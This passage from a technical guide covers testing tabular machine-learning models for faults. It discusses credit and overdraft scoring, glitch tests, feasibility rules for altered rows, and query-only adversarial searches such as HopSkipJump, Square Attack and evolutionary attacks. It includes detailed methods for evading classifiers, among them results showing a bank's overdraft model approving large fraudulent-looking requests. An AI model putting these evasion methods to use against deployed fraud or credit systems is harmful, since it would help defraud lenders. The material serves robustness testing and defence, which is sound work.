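Hall also tried to derive rules from the errors of his companion model. He trained a small decision tree to predict the size of the model's error for each test customer who had repaid. The errors were largest for customers who were at least two months late in September and at least one month late in both May and June, with an August bill below NT$18,776.50. He suggested a rule that treats the model as likely to be wrong about such customers.

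The evidence doesn't support that rule. For a customer who repaid, the error is −ln(1 − f(x)), which depends only on the score. So the tree found which records get high scores, and many customers with those records do default. To find where the model is unreliable, Hall would have had to include the defaulters and compare scores with default rates.

### Disagreement with a simpler model

A tester can also compare the model with a benchmark that is easier to understand, and flag a row when

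|f(x) − g(x)| > δ,

where g is the benchmark's score. Hall compared his companion model with a penalised logistic regression. At thresholds of 0.25 for the boosted trees and 0.30 for the regression, the regression was right and the trees were wrong about 502 of the 9,054 test customers. In 492 of these cases, the trees had predicted a default that never happened.

One of them was a 34-year-old woman who was three months late in August but paying on time in September, and her bills never exceeded NT$1,600. The trees gave her a 0.52 probability of default and the regression gave her 0.23. This looks like a useful lead, since the trees may give too much weight to old delays on tiny debts. The trees gave another customer 0.254 and the regression gave 0.262, and the models reached different decisions only because their thresholds differed. Comparing scores instead of decisions avoids false leads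 of this kind.

When two models assign different classes to an altered row, one of them must be wrong, and it may be the simpler one. Hall's boosted trees had a lower average error on the test set than the simpler model, 0.426 against 0.461. A simple benchmark could still expose the over-limit flaw. If a regression gives payments a negative weight, each extra dollar lowers its log-odds of default by the same amount, while the trees' scores level off. But the regression would also be extrapolating for huge payments, so the tester would still have to decide which model was closer to the truth.

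### Glitches: outputs that change and change back

Chandra and colleagues (2025) proposed a test that needs neither a true class nor a known direction. They define a glitch as a small range of one feature in which the output changes abruptly and then changes back. It consists of three rows, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ only in feature i, with x⁻ᵢ < xᵢ < x⁺ᵢ. The outer rows get the same class and the middle row gets the other one. The glitch has magnitude α if both jumps are large for the distance covered:

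min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x⁺) − f(x)|) ≥ α · (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ).

Suppose the two-tree model had a third tree that added 1.5 to the log-odds for payments between 3,000 and 3,200. A punctual customer's probability of default would be 0.33 with a payment of 2,900, 0.69 with 3,100 and 0.33 with 3,300. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would predict default only for the middle payment. That pattern is hard to justify, whether larger payments should raise or lower the risk.

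A glitch requires at least two splits on the same feature, one on each side of the middle row. The original two-tree model splits each feature only once, so it can't have any. If a smooth model's score can change by at most L per unit of input, no glitch has a magnitude above L/2, because the middle row is always within half the total distance of one of its neighbours. Tree ensembles have no such limit because their scores jump at every split.

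### How glitches compare with other violations

Chandra and colleagues compared glitches with robustness violations, which are cases where a model assigns nearby rows to different classes. They used two tree ensembles for each of five datasets, one ordinary and one trained for robustness. For each model, they sampled 100 test points per feature and searched around each point. They then sorted the robustness violations by whether the training labels gave reason to expect the change in class.

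| Model | Expected violations | Unexpected | Undecided | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 190 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 104 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Diabetes, robust | 389 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 349 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| IJCNN benchmark, robust | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 |
| IJCNN benchmark, ordinary | 133 | 217 | 46 | 31 |
| Web spam, robust | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0 |
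| Web spam, ordinary | 10 | 96 | 19 | 72 |
| Handwritten digits, robust | 784 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 2,341 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The paper concludes that robustness violations greatly overstate the number of anomalies because so many are expected. This holds for the breast cancer, diabetes and digit models, but in the other four, unexpected violations outnumber expected ones. For the robust IJCNN model, a search around roughly 2,200 points found 258 violations, of which 35 were expected, 137 were unexpected and 86 were undecided. The robust web spam model had 333 unexpected violations and no glitches, so a tester looking only for glitches would have found nothing.

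Simple checks of direction flagged many more cases. On 10,000 random points per model, the share that violated monotonicity ranged from 0.6% for the ordinary digit model to 35% for the ordinary diabetes model. Many of these violations were expected too, because the true relationship doesn't always run one way. Glitches are rarer because they need both a reversal and a change of class. Someone who knows the subject has to judge what share are real faults, because the counts don't show it.

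Chandra and colleagues give the full data rows for one glitch in a breast cancer model. As a measure of indentations in the outlines of cell nuclei rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the model's output fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rose back up to 0.71. The other 21 features stayed fixed.

However, the printed rows couldn't belong to a real patient. The standard error of the radius is −0.6, and a standard error can't be negative. The "worst" area, which averages the three largest values, is 653.59, below the overall average of 698.8. A patient with possible measurements might fall into the same cells and show the same glitch, but these rows don't establish that.

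### Running times

Searching around a single test point took less than a second. Chandra and colleagues also searched the whole input space of 15 models, including the ten above, by extending the solver encoding that Kantchelian and colleagues used for evasion. Deciding whether a glitch of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for trees four levels deep, so no known method is fast in every case.

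With a limit of 5,000 seconds, the search for any glitch of magnitude 0.001 or more succeeded on 14 of the 15 models, taking between 0.006 seconds and about seven minutes. It timed out on the robust digit model, which has 1,000 trees, but searching that model one feature at a time found glitches in 254 features. Finding the largest glitch was much harder, and five of the 15 searches timed out. In four of those five, the solver still returned the best glitch it had found, and in the fifth it returned a tiny one.

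The model closest to credit scoring predicts bankruptcy and has 200 trees and 16 features. The search found a first glitch in 7.5 seconds and eventually found one in every feature, taking an average of 39 seconds per feature. These searches used Gurobi, a solver for optimisation problems with whole-number variables. On the ordinary diabetes model, Gurobi took an average of 0.78 seconds per feature, while Z3, a solver for logical formulas, took 1,149. On ten of the models, Z3 didn't finish searching any feature within the time limit.

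### What a glitch test cannot catch

If a score can move in only one direction as a feature rises, it can't change and then change back. Hall constrained all 23 features of his credit model in this way, so the model has no glitches. It still has the over-limit flaw, which a glitch test would miss. The test checks for reversals, but a late customer's score is wrong because it hardly moves as the payment grows.

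A single jump in the wrong direction isn't a glitch either, so the test would miss the applicant whose loan shrinks when the contract length goes from 9 to 10. It would also miss Chen and Ye's borrower, who gains by paying later, because one count falls while another rises. The test also doesn't detect a swing that stays on one side of the threshold, such as a probability that goes from 0.05 to 0.20 and back, which would matter to a lender that sets interest rates by the score.

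Some glitches are also correct predictions. In Hall's test data, the default rate was 12.4% for repayment status −2, 16.8% for −1 and 12.1% for 0. An accurate model with a threshold of 15% would predict default only for −1, and the test would report a glitch. The codes stand for different kinds of card use, so the risk need not rise or fall steadily from one to the next.

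## Describing which rows can occur

Several of the rows discussed so far could never reach a model in practice. The breast cancer glitch involves a negative standard error, and Hall's search produced thousands of rows describing customers with late payments who paid far more than they owed while their bills stayed the same. To avoid such rows, a tester writes rules for what counts as a feasible row and restricts the search to rows that follow them. Image researchers could mostly skip this step because slightly altering a photograph's pixels still produces a valid image.

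### Why a small distance is not enough

A search for adversarial images usually requires ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, which means the altered input x′ must stay within a small distance ε of the original x. Many researchers apply this rule to tables too. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies, 34 of which include such a distance in the attack's objective. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same limit of 0.05 for every feature that an attacker can change.

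But the features in a table have different units, so the same limit on changes has different effects in different columns. Suppose a tester rescales each feature in Hall's card data to run from 0 to 1 and allows changes of up to 0.05. September payments run from 0 to NT$873,552, so a payment may move by about NT$43,700, which is more than customer 18421's credit limit. The repayment status runs from −2 to 8, so it may move by half a month, too little to reach the next code.

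Categorical values have no natural distance between them. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change to a fraud model's input, and no formula can answer that. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature, but it may give a lender good reason to refuse a loan.

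Columns also depend on one another. Raising a loan by 1% without changing the monthly instalment gives an impossible row. Raising both by 20% is a much larger change, but it gives a row that can occur. A tight limit on the size of changes would also hide the fault in Hall's model, which is visible only when a customer who owes NT$20,018 makes a large payment and it barely helps.

### Limiting the cost instead

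Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with the cost of a change to the attacker, so the search is limited to changes with c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is now a budget. The cost can be in money, and raising a value may cost more than lowering it. They also subtract the cost from the attacker's gain. If evading a fraud detector requires a new $300 phone, a $200 fraudulent transaction loses money, while a $2,000 one makes a profit of $1,700.

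The defender has to estimate these costs, but a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker who can buy phones cheaply also withstands one who pays more for them.

Costs are useful for studying fraud but less so for finding faults. A tester needs to know how the model scores a customer who has fallen two months behind, even though nobody would pay to make that happen. Kireev and colleagues also don't require the true class to stay the same, so the model may be scoring some of the rows within an attacker's budget correctly.

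### The rules a tester writes down

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the rules into four kinds: which features can change, what range each feature has, what type each feature is, and how features relate to each other.

The purpose of the search determines which features can change. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, built a credit model with 47 features from public data on Lending Club loans. They held 19 fixed because the lender, not the applicant, controls them. A tester looking for faults can vary those 19 as well, so it's best to keep the list of fixed features separate from the feasibility rules.

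Ranges are easy to write but often too loose. The Lending Club rules limit each feature to the range between its lowest and highest values in the training data. In Hall's card data, the same approach would allow every customer to pay NT$873,552 because one customer did. It would also rule out a payment of NT$900,000, although nothing prevents a customer from making one.

A feature's type specifies whether it is continuous, a whole number or a category. Many models store a category in one-hot form, with one column per possible value, where the matching column holds 1 and the others hold 0. For three types of housing, (0, 1, 0) is a valid entry, but (0, 1, 1) is invalid because it puts a person in two categories at once, and (0, 0.6, 0.4) is invalid because each column must hold 0 or 1.

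Relations take the most work, because someone has to know how the columns came about. A borrower's open accounts can't exceed their total accounts. The monthly instalment I on a Lending Club loan follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

For a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, the instalment is $332.14.

Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 38 enforced types or ranges, 33 held some features fixed and 28 enforced relations between features. Only 13 did all three. Thirteen studies tried to preserve relations without stating them, mostly by having a generative model imitate real rows. This is risky. In one experiment that the review cites, up to 99% of generated rows broke the rules.

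A tester should run the rules on real rows before using them in a search. The plausible rule "a bill never exceeds the credit limit" is false in Hall's data, which include a customer whose bill did exceed it. Software can also mine rules from data, as the attack CaFA does, but these rules can forbid combinations that are merely rare. A mined rule could easily exclude late customers who pay more than their limit, and the search would then never find the fault in Hall's model.

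### Turning a rule into a penalty

The 2021 framework converts each rule into a penalty, because a yes-or-no check would not indicate how to fix a row that breaks the rule. The penalty is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows as the row moves further from satisfying it.

| Rule | Penalty | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | The larger of 0 and a − b | 12 open accounts, 9 in total | 3 |
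| a = b | Absolute value of a − b | Instalment of $332.14 after the loan rises to $12,000, which requires $398.57 | 66.43 |
| a is in a list | Distance to the nearest entry | Repayment status of 1.43, whole numbers only | 0.43 |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | Sum of the two penalties | The accounts and the instalment above | 69.43 |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | Smaller of the two penalties | Nothing overdue, or at least one month late; the row has $500 overdue and 0 months late | 1 |

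The search then tries to reduce the total penalty while pushing the score towards an error. The features need a common scale first. Without one, the instalment contributes 66.43 of the total 69.43, so the search would focus on reducing that penalty and neglect the three impossible accounts. Scaling doesn't affect the final check, since a feasible row has a penalty of zero on every rule.

Two such rules would have changed Hall's search. The first is that the new charges implied by a customer's bills and payment can't be negative unless there was a refund. In one tenth of the rows in Hall's grid, customer 18421's September payment is changed to zero but both bills stay the same, which implies new charges of about −NT$1,000. These rows include the highest-scoring ones.

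A tester might also require that a late customer's new charges not exceed her credit limit. If the bills stay unchanged, even the smallest nonzero payment in the grid implies charges about NT$64,700 over customer 18421's limit, and the penalty equals that excess. This rule is a judgement about how late customers behave, so a tester might prefer to treat rows that break it as doubtful rather than impossible.

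### Repairing a broken row

Some rules are simple enough to restore directly. In the 2023 attack, the repair step rounds whole-number features back towards their original values. If the search raises the number of accounts from 2 to 3.6, the repair makes it 3, and if it lowers the number from 5 to 3.6, the repair makes it 4. Rounding in this direction can't take a feature out of range, because its original value was in range.

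The repair also handles equations that define one feature in terms of others. When the loan rises to $12,000, it recalculates the instalment as $398.57. It doesn't handle rules such as "open accounts don't exceed total accounts", where changing either number could fix a violation, so the penalty has to guide the search on those.

For customer 18421, a repair could keep her new charges at their real level of about NT$320 and recalculate the September bill. If she pays the August bill in full, the September bill becomes NT$320, which is the fairer test that Hall didn't run. If she pays NT$105,700, the September bill becomes about −NT$85,400, meaning the bank owes her money. The tester then needs a rule for how much customers can overpay.

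A repair can also undo the error that the search found, so the tester must score the repaired row again. Simonetto and colleagues tested this on neural networks in 2021 by running PGD, a standard gradient-based search, and then using a solver to find the nearest row that satisfied the rules. On a model that detects traffic from hijacked computers, the solver repaired every row, but the model then classified all of them correctly. On the Lending Club model, the solver could repair only 2.43% of the rows, and none remained misclassified. Adding penalties for breaking the rules to PGD raised its success rate on Lending Club from 0% to 9.85%, and an evolutionary search that used the same rules reached 97.48%.

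### Columns computed from raw records

In many tabular models, most inputs are computed from raw data. A fraud model may receive the amount of a card transaction, the card's total spending in the last hour, the number of transactions on the card in the last day, and a measure of how unusual the amount is for that card. All these columns come from the same list of transactions. The fraud model in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) had about 250 computed features.

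Suppose a card has made 12 transactions in the last hour, totalling $1,200, and the latest was for $100. If the search cuts the latest amount to $50, the total falls to $1,150, the average falls from $100 to $95.83, and the ratio of the latest amount to the average falls from 1 to 0.52. A search that changes only the amount column produces a row that no list of transactions could generate.

Working backwards from the columns to the raw transactions is much harder. If a search raises a card's daily count from 5 to 12, someone has to find seven more transactions for that day, and moving them from other days changes those days' counts too. Melo and colleagues therefore alter the raw transaction and recompute the columns. For instance, when a fraudster switches to a fresh card, the daily count drops to 1.

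They also define the attacker's cost on the raw transaction. After interviewing fraud specialists, they set the cost, out of 100 points, at 4 for disguising a location, up to 26 for changing the amount and 49 for switching to a completely different card.

Recomputing every column for every trial is slow, especially when a transaction moves in time and enters or leaves many time windows. Melo and colleagues approximate the new values instead. For busy merchants they look up the average value at the new time, and for individual cards they train models to predict the value. They drop the features that these models predict badly. A tester who uses these approximations should recompute any interesting row exactly before reporting it. The lender's code already turns transactions into features, so this check needs no new formulas.

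### A bank's overdraft model

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tried these ideas on a working system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg. The system approves overdrafts automatically and sends the requests it rejects to an employee. It uses a random forest with 500 trees and 46 features, 16 of which an outsider could influence. It was right 80% of the time on test data.

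The first three attacks were standard ones, and every row they produced broke at least one of the bank's rules. One attack flips the tests inside each tree until the forest's decision changes, and it succeeded on 74.86% of the starting rows. The other two, PGD and CW2, are gradient-based, so they ran on a neural network trained to imitate the forest. PGD succeeded on 17.30% of the starting rows and CW2 on 80.00%. PGD's rows were infeasible even though they were very close to the originals, at an average distance of 0.10 on features scaled from 0 to 1.

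A confidentiality agreement kept the rules secret, so outsiders can't tell which ones the attacks broke. One equation could account for much of the result. If the model includes a debt ratio calculated from income and repayments, any attack that changes only one of the three values produces an invalid row. With a simple repair, some of the discarded rows might have revealed real faults.

Ghamizi and colleagues then built CoEvA2, an evolutionary search that minimises

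2·(probability of the correct class) + 1·(distance) + 100·(1 / overdraft amount) + 1,000·(average penalty).

The large weight on the penalty makes the search put feasibility first. The search was run from 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected, and was compared with simpler searches.

| Search | Satisfied the rules | Changed the decision | Did both | Did both, with an overdraft above 1,000 |
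|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree attack, extended to consider the rules | 0.20% | 25.85% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalties alone | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| CoEvA2 without the distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 without the overdraft amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |

The full search succeeded from 8.45% of the starting rows, or about 340 requests, and produced more than 13,000 feasible rows. In the successful searches, the requested overdraft quickly rose to 100 million currency units, the most the system could authorise. An approval that large is much easier to identify as a mistake than a flipped decision alone. The 4,000 searches took about 24 days. After Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the forest on 4,000 of the rows they had found, the same search failed from all 4,000 new starting rows.

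The 8.45% figure counts only overdrafts large enough to be worth an attacker's effort. A tester looking for any wrong approval would start from the 17.2%, or from the 18.79% that the search found when it ignored the amount. They would still have to check whether some of those smaller overdrafts should have been approved.

Strangely, the search that used only penalties never satisfied the rules. CoEvA2 starts from random values for the 16 changeable features, which can be far from anything feasible. The distance term pulls the search back towards the real row, where feasible rows are easier to find, though not every nearby row is feasible. Simonetto and colleagues found that starting from copies of the real row, which already satisfies every rule, worked better in their 2021 framework.

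### AURORA's test of a network model

In November 2026, Silva and colleagues published a test of AURORA on a model that detects network intrusions. The model used CatBoost, a library for boosted trees, and was 99.74% accurate. It had only four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the network protocol and the state of the connection. The last two were categorical and one-hot encoded.

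AURORA searched from 1,000 test rows. It ran HopSkipJump, a query-only search designed for images, once in its original form and once with a repair at the end. The repair rounds the number of bytes and, for each categorical feature, sets the column with the highest value to 1 and the rest to 0. A2PM, a query-only search designed for tables, keeps to patterns that the tester configures.

| Search | Predictions changed | After AURORA's discount | Typical distance |
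|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, original | 81.8% | 0.12% | 147.22 |
| HopSkipJump, with repair | 42.9% | 42.9% | 4.0 |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% | 2.05 |

The original HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1. AURORA's discount depends on how far the typical distance exceeds a threshold T, which was about 4.03 here. If x is the excess, the discount factor is 1 when x is zero, falls steadily to 0.1 when x = T, and beyond that is

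T / (20 · (x − T/2)).

For the original HopSkipJump, x is 143.19 and the factor is about 0.00143, which reduces 81.8% to 0.12%. So the 0.12% isn't the share of rows that were valid and changed the prediction. A direct count of those rows would be easier to interpret.

The threshold is also loose. It allows a distance of 2 for each categorical feature, which is exactly the distance added by switching one category, plus a small amount for the numeric features. A search can therefore change both the protocol and the connection state, half of the model's inputs, without any discount. The extra penalty for invalid categories applies only to rows beyond the threshold, so a row with two active protocols and no other change would count in full.

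These rules also don't cover relations between features. The "reset" state belongs to TCP, so a row that combines it with UDP can't occur, but the repair treats the two features separately. For A2PM, Silva and colleagues also configured combinations of categories, which makes its rows more believable. Even so, a connection with a different protocol and state may be a different kind of traffic. AURORA counts every changed prediction, so the 89.2% probably includes some where the new prediction is correct.

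### How invalid rows distort the result

Counting invalid rows as successes makes a model look weaker than it is. Anyone who read only the first column of the AURORA table would conclude that HopSkipJump could defeat the model on 81.8% of rows, when most of those rows could never occur. Published success rates can have the same problem. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks on a lending model don't fully encode feasibility rules or lenders' checks on applicants.

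Throwing out invalid rows can make a model look safer than it is. Simonetto and colleagues' 2023 benchmark counts an invalid row as a failed attack, which is sensible if the search was designed to follow the rules. If it wasn't, the low success rate reflects a poor search. By that measure, none of the three standard attacks succeeded against the bank's overdraft model, but CoEvA2 then found more than 13,000 feasible rows that evaded it.

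AURORA's overall score shows the same effect. The score is

100 − (discounted success rate of targeted attacks + discounted share of changed predictions + relative loss of accuracy) / 3.

The model averaged 65 across all the searches suited to tables, and scored 13 when AURORA counted only the most effective ones. With the original image methods, it scored 83 and 73, which AURORA labels "very robust" and "robust". Silva and colleagues present the 83 and 73 as a warning about unsuitable tests.

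The scores are high because the formula discounts the first two of its three terms for unrealistic rows. It does not discount the third, the loss of accuracy. In the worst case for the image methods, the terms are 0.14, 0.12 and 81.07, which gives a score of 73. Even if invalid rows reduced the accuracy to zero, the score could hardly fall below 67, and the model would still count as "robust".

The average of 65 is also too favorable to the model. It includes a search called ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs and didn't change a single prediction, probably because a tree ensemble's score is flat almost everywhere. Leaving ZOO out would lower the average to a little over 50. ZOO's results don't belong in the average because a search that can't work on a model provides no evidence of how safe the model is.

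### Breaking the rules on purpose

Testers sometimes use invalid rows to check that the system around the model catches them. Simonetto and colleagues describe a monitor that quarantines any row that breaks a rule and returns a rejection. To test such a monitor, the tester sends invalid rows to the whole system, not just to the model, and records whether it blocks them. The tester should count these results separately, because an invalid row that gets through shows a fault in the input check, whatever score the model gives it.

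Wild values such as 247,739 in a one-hot column are a reasonable first test, but almost any check should stop them. A harder test is a row that breaks one rule by the smallest possible amount, such as one with ten open accounts out of nine, two active categories, or an instalment that is a dollar too low. The tester can easily produce such rows by searching for a penalty just above zero on one rule and zero on all the others.

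Hall's model scores a missing repayment status as if it were the best status, so a tester should also send a row with that field blank through the lender's application form and data feed. If either one accepts the blank, the flaw can affect real decisions.

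## Searching with the model's outputs alone

Once a tester has a test for wrong scores and a set of feasibility rules, the simplest way to search is to send rows to the model and look only at its outputs. This query-only search works on any kind of model, including one a lender has bought and can't inspect. Some methods need the score, while others need only the predicted class. They use anywhere from a few hundred to over a million queries (rows sent to the model).

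### Sweeps, grids and random rows

A one-feature sweep changes one value of the starting row at a time. Trying ten values for each of the 23 features in Hall's card data takes 230 queries. A sweep can find flaws that a single change exposes, such as the missing repayment status that scored like the best one, but not flaws that appear only when two features change together.

A grid tries every combination of the chosen values, so each extra feature multiplies the number of rows by ten.

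| Features varied together | Rows in one grid | Rows in the grids for every such set of features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 230 |
| 2 | 100 | 25,300 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,771,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 88,550,000 |
| 23 | 10²³ | 10²³ |

Hall searched one set of four features out of a possible 8,855. At a million rows per second, searching the grids for all 8,855 sets would take about a minute and a half, but searching the grid of all 23 features would take about three billion years. With a fast model, a tester can search every pair and triple of features around a starting row before trying a more sophisticated method.

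The spacing of the values matters as much as their number. Hall's evenly spaced grid skipped the range of most customers' payments. To space values by quantiles, the tester sorts the real payments and takes the ones 5%, 15%, 25% and so on to 95% of the way through the list. Eight of the ten values would then be NT$5,006 or less, as most real payments are. Quantiles leave out rare large payments, so the tester should add the highest real payment and any amounts that matter for this customer, such as her latest bill and her credit limit. For a coded feature such as repayment status, the values to test are the codes from −2 to 8, plus a blank.

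Random rows suit cases where the tester doesn't know which features to combine. If a fault covers a share p of the rows that the generator can produce, n independent rows hit it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

so a 95% chance of a hit takes about 3/p rows. A fault that needs three features to be in a particular tenth of their range takes about 3,000 rows, and one that needs six takes about three million. Most rows with independently drawn columns also break the feasibility rules. Replacing a few values in a real row usually breaks fewer.

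### Walking back along the boundary

A search that sees only the class can't tell whether a change brought the row closer to flipping. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this problem by starting from a row that the model already puts in another class, however far it is from the original. Their Boundary Attack then walks back towards the original:

1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
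2. If the row is still in the other class, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new row if it is still in the other class. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
4. Adjust the sideways step so that about half of those steps succeed, and shorten the step towards the original if it fails too often.

The walk ends when the step towards the original has shrunk to almost nothing. On a large image classifier, the walk took about 1.2 million queries per image. The attack can use almost any yes-or-no condition instead of checking whether the input is in the other class. A tester could require that the model predicts default, that the payment clears the debt and that the row satisfies every rule. But if the rules include an equation, such as the one for loan instalments, nearly every random step will fail unless the search repairs the row before checking it.

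Boundary Attack discards its failed steps. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, learns from them. It repeats three steps:

1. Search between the flipped row and the original, halving the gap each time, until the row lies almost on the boundary.
2. Try B small random steps of size δ in directions u₁ to u_B. Let φ be +1 if the step ends in the other class and −1 if it doesn't. The average (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b estimates the direction that leads away from the original class.
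3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the row is in the other class.

After 1,000 queries on small colour photographs, HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were a median distance of 0.56 from the originals, compared with 2.78 for Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13 and 0.27.

For the customer in the two-tree credit model who is two months late and has paid 20,000, the search can start from the same customer with no delay. The halving search tries delays of 1 month ("repay"), 1.5 months ("default") and 1.25 months ("repay"), and continues until it ends just below 1.5. From there, small steps towards a shorter delay keep the prediction at "repay" and small steps towards a longer one change it to "default", so the estimated direction is correct even though the score is flat on both sides.

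But no customer is 1.49 months late. Rounding to 1 gives a customer the model is right to accept, and rounding back towards the original value, to 2, undoes the flip. The search has found the nearest decision boundary, which is not a flaw in the model. If the tester fixes lateness at two months, no payment flips the prediction, so the walk has no starting point. This failure to start points to the real flaw, so testers should record such cases.

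### Estimating slopes from queries

If the model returns a score, a search can measure how the score responds to each feature. ZOO, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimates the slope for feature i from two queries:

slope ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where h is a small step and eᵢ means that only feature i changes. The search then moves the features in the direction that favours a wrong class. One image classifier takes 268,203 input values, so a full set of slopes would cost 536,406 queries, and ZOO therefore updates one value or a small batch at a time. For a table with 23 features, a full set costs only 46.

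The method assumes a smooth score, but a tree ensemble's score is flat within each cell. Suppose the late customer in the two-tree model has paid 6,000 and h is 100. Payments of 5,900 and 6,100 both score 0.71, so the slope is zero and doesn't reveal the split at 5,000. For a payment of 4,950, the two scores are 0.86 and 0.71, and the slope is −0.00075. With an h of 60 it would be −0.00125, although the model hasn't changed. Near a split, the estimate depends on the choice of h, and elsewhere it is zero. A much larger h would reach more splits, but a sweep does the same job and is easier to interpret.

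### Random steps that keep improvements

Square Attack needs no slopes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which differs from drawing random rows because every step starts from the best row so far. The search minimises

(score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class),

which is negative once the class has flipped. It proposes a random change, keeps it only if this number falls, and stops at the first flip.

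On images, each change sets a square of neighbouring pixels to the edge of the allowed range, ε above or below their original values. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. In a run of 10,000 steps, the share of the image that each square covers halves after steps 10, 50, 200 and 1,000, and four more times after that.

Columns in a table have no such neighbours, so a tabular version would change a random set of columns, perhaps 10 of 20 at first and one at the end. Its large steps can cross the edges of cells, so flat scores are less of an obstacle. With trees, a change often leaves the score equal, and the search rejects any such change. Accepting ties would let it drift towards the edge of a cell. The search also tries only the two ends of each range, so it can miss a glitch in the middle.

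*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) compared the three methods on XGBoost models and random forests that detect phishing and hostile network traffic. The limit on how far each feature could move ranged from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives the XGBoost models' accuracy averaged over these limits, so a lower number means a more effective search.

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
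|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 48 features | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 network traffic, 43 features | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT device traffic, 10 features | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic, 83 features | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

ZOO did worst even though it had the most queries to flip a row at a given limit. It had between about 220 and 1,680, depending on the number of features, while Square Attack had 150. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference on the phishing model, which would have seemed almost perfectly robust if tested with ZOO alone.

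ZOO was more effective on the random forests, with averages between 0.65 and 0.92. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the smoothing effect of averaging many trees, but a forest's score is still flat within each cell. Their forests had deeper trees than the XGBoost models, so the cells were probably smaller and ZOO's steps probably crossed more cell boundaries.

The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the accuracies. The searches followed no feasibility rules, even though some network features are calculated from others. Many features of the phishing data have only two or three possible values, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations gives them fractional values that no real page could have. HopSkipJump also used only 20 random steps per direction estimate, while its inventors started with 100.

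### MoEvA2: three goals at once

MoEvA2, the evolutionary search that Simonetto and colleagues ran on the Lending Club loans, looks for a wrong class, a small change and satisfied rules at the same time. It works on a population of candidate rows:

1. **Population.** Fill the population with copies of the real row.
2. **Crossover.** Pick pairs of parents and swap the columns between two random cut points. The children inherit blocks of values that already fit together.
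3. **Mutation.** Randomly alter some of the changeable features, staying within each feature's range.
4. **Evaluation.** Calculate three numbers for each row: the model's probability for the original class, the distance from the real row and the total penalty for broken rules.
5. **Survival.** Keep the best rows by these three numbers and return to step 2.

The survival step compares rows on probability, distance and penalty, where lower is better. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. For example, row A, with a probability of 0.40, a distance of 0.15 and no penalty, dominates row B, with 0.45, 0.18 and no penalty. Row C, with 0.30, 0.19 and a penalty of 2, has a lower probability than A but breaks a rule, so neither dominates the other. The search ranks A and C, which no other row dominates, ahead of B. When too many rows qualify, it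 favours a varied selection. Comparing rows by dominance removes the need for fixed weights like those in CoEvA2, the earlier search on the bank's overdraft model.

The credit test started from 4,000 loans in the "not repaid" class and ran for 100 generations. An altered loan counted as a success if the model classified it as "repaid", it satisfied every rule, and it lay within a distance of 0.2 of the original loan, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48% of the loans for the neural network and 41.51% for a random forest with 125 trees. An attack designed for trees, which ignored the rules, had no successes on the forest.

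The distance limit allows one feature to move by 0.2 of its range, or all 28 changeable features by about 0.04 of their ranges each. Switching a one-hot category changes two columns by 1, a distance of 1.41, so no successful row could have a different category from the original. The results cover only small changes to numeric features. Both models had an AUC of just 0.72, and many of the loans may have been close to the threshold, where a small change can reasonably alter the decision. The success rate doesn't separate those loans from real faults.

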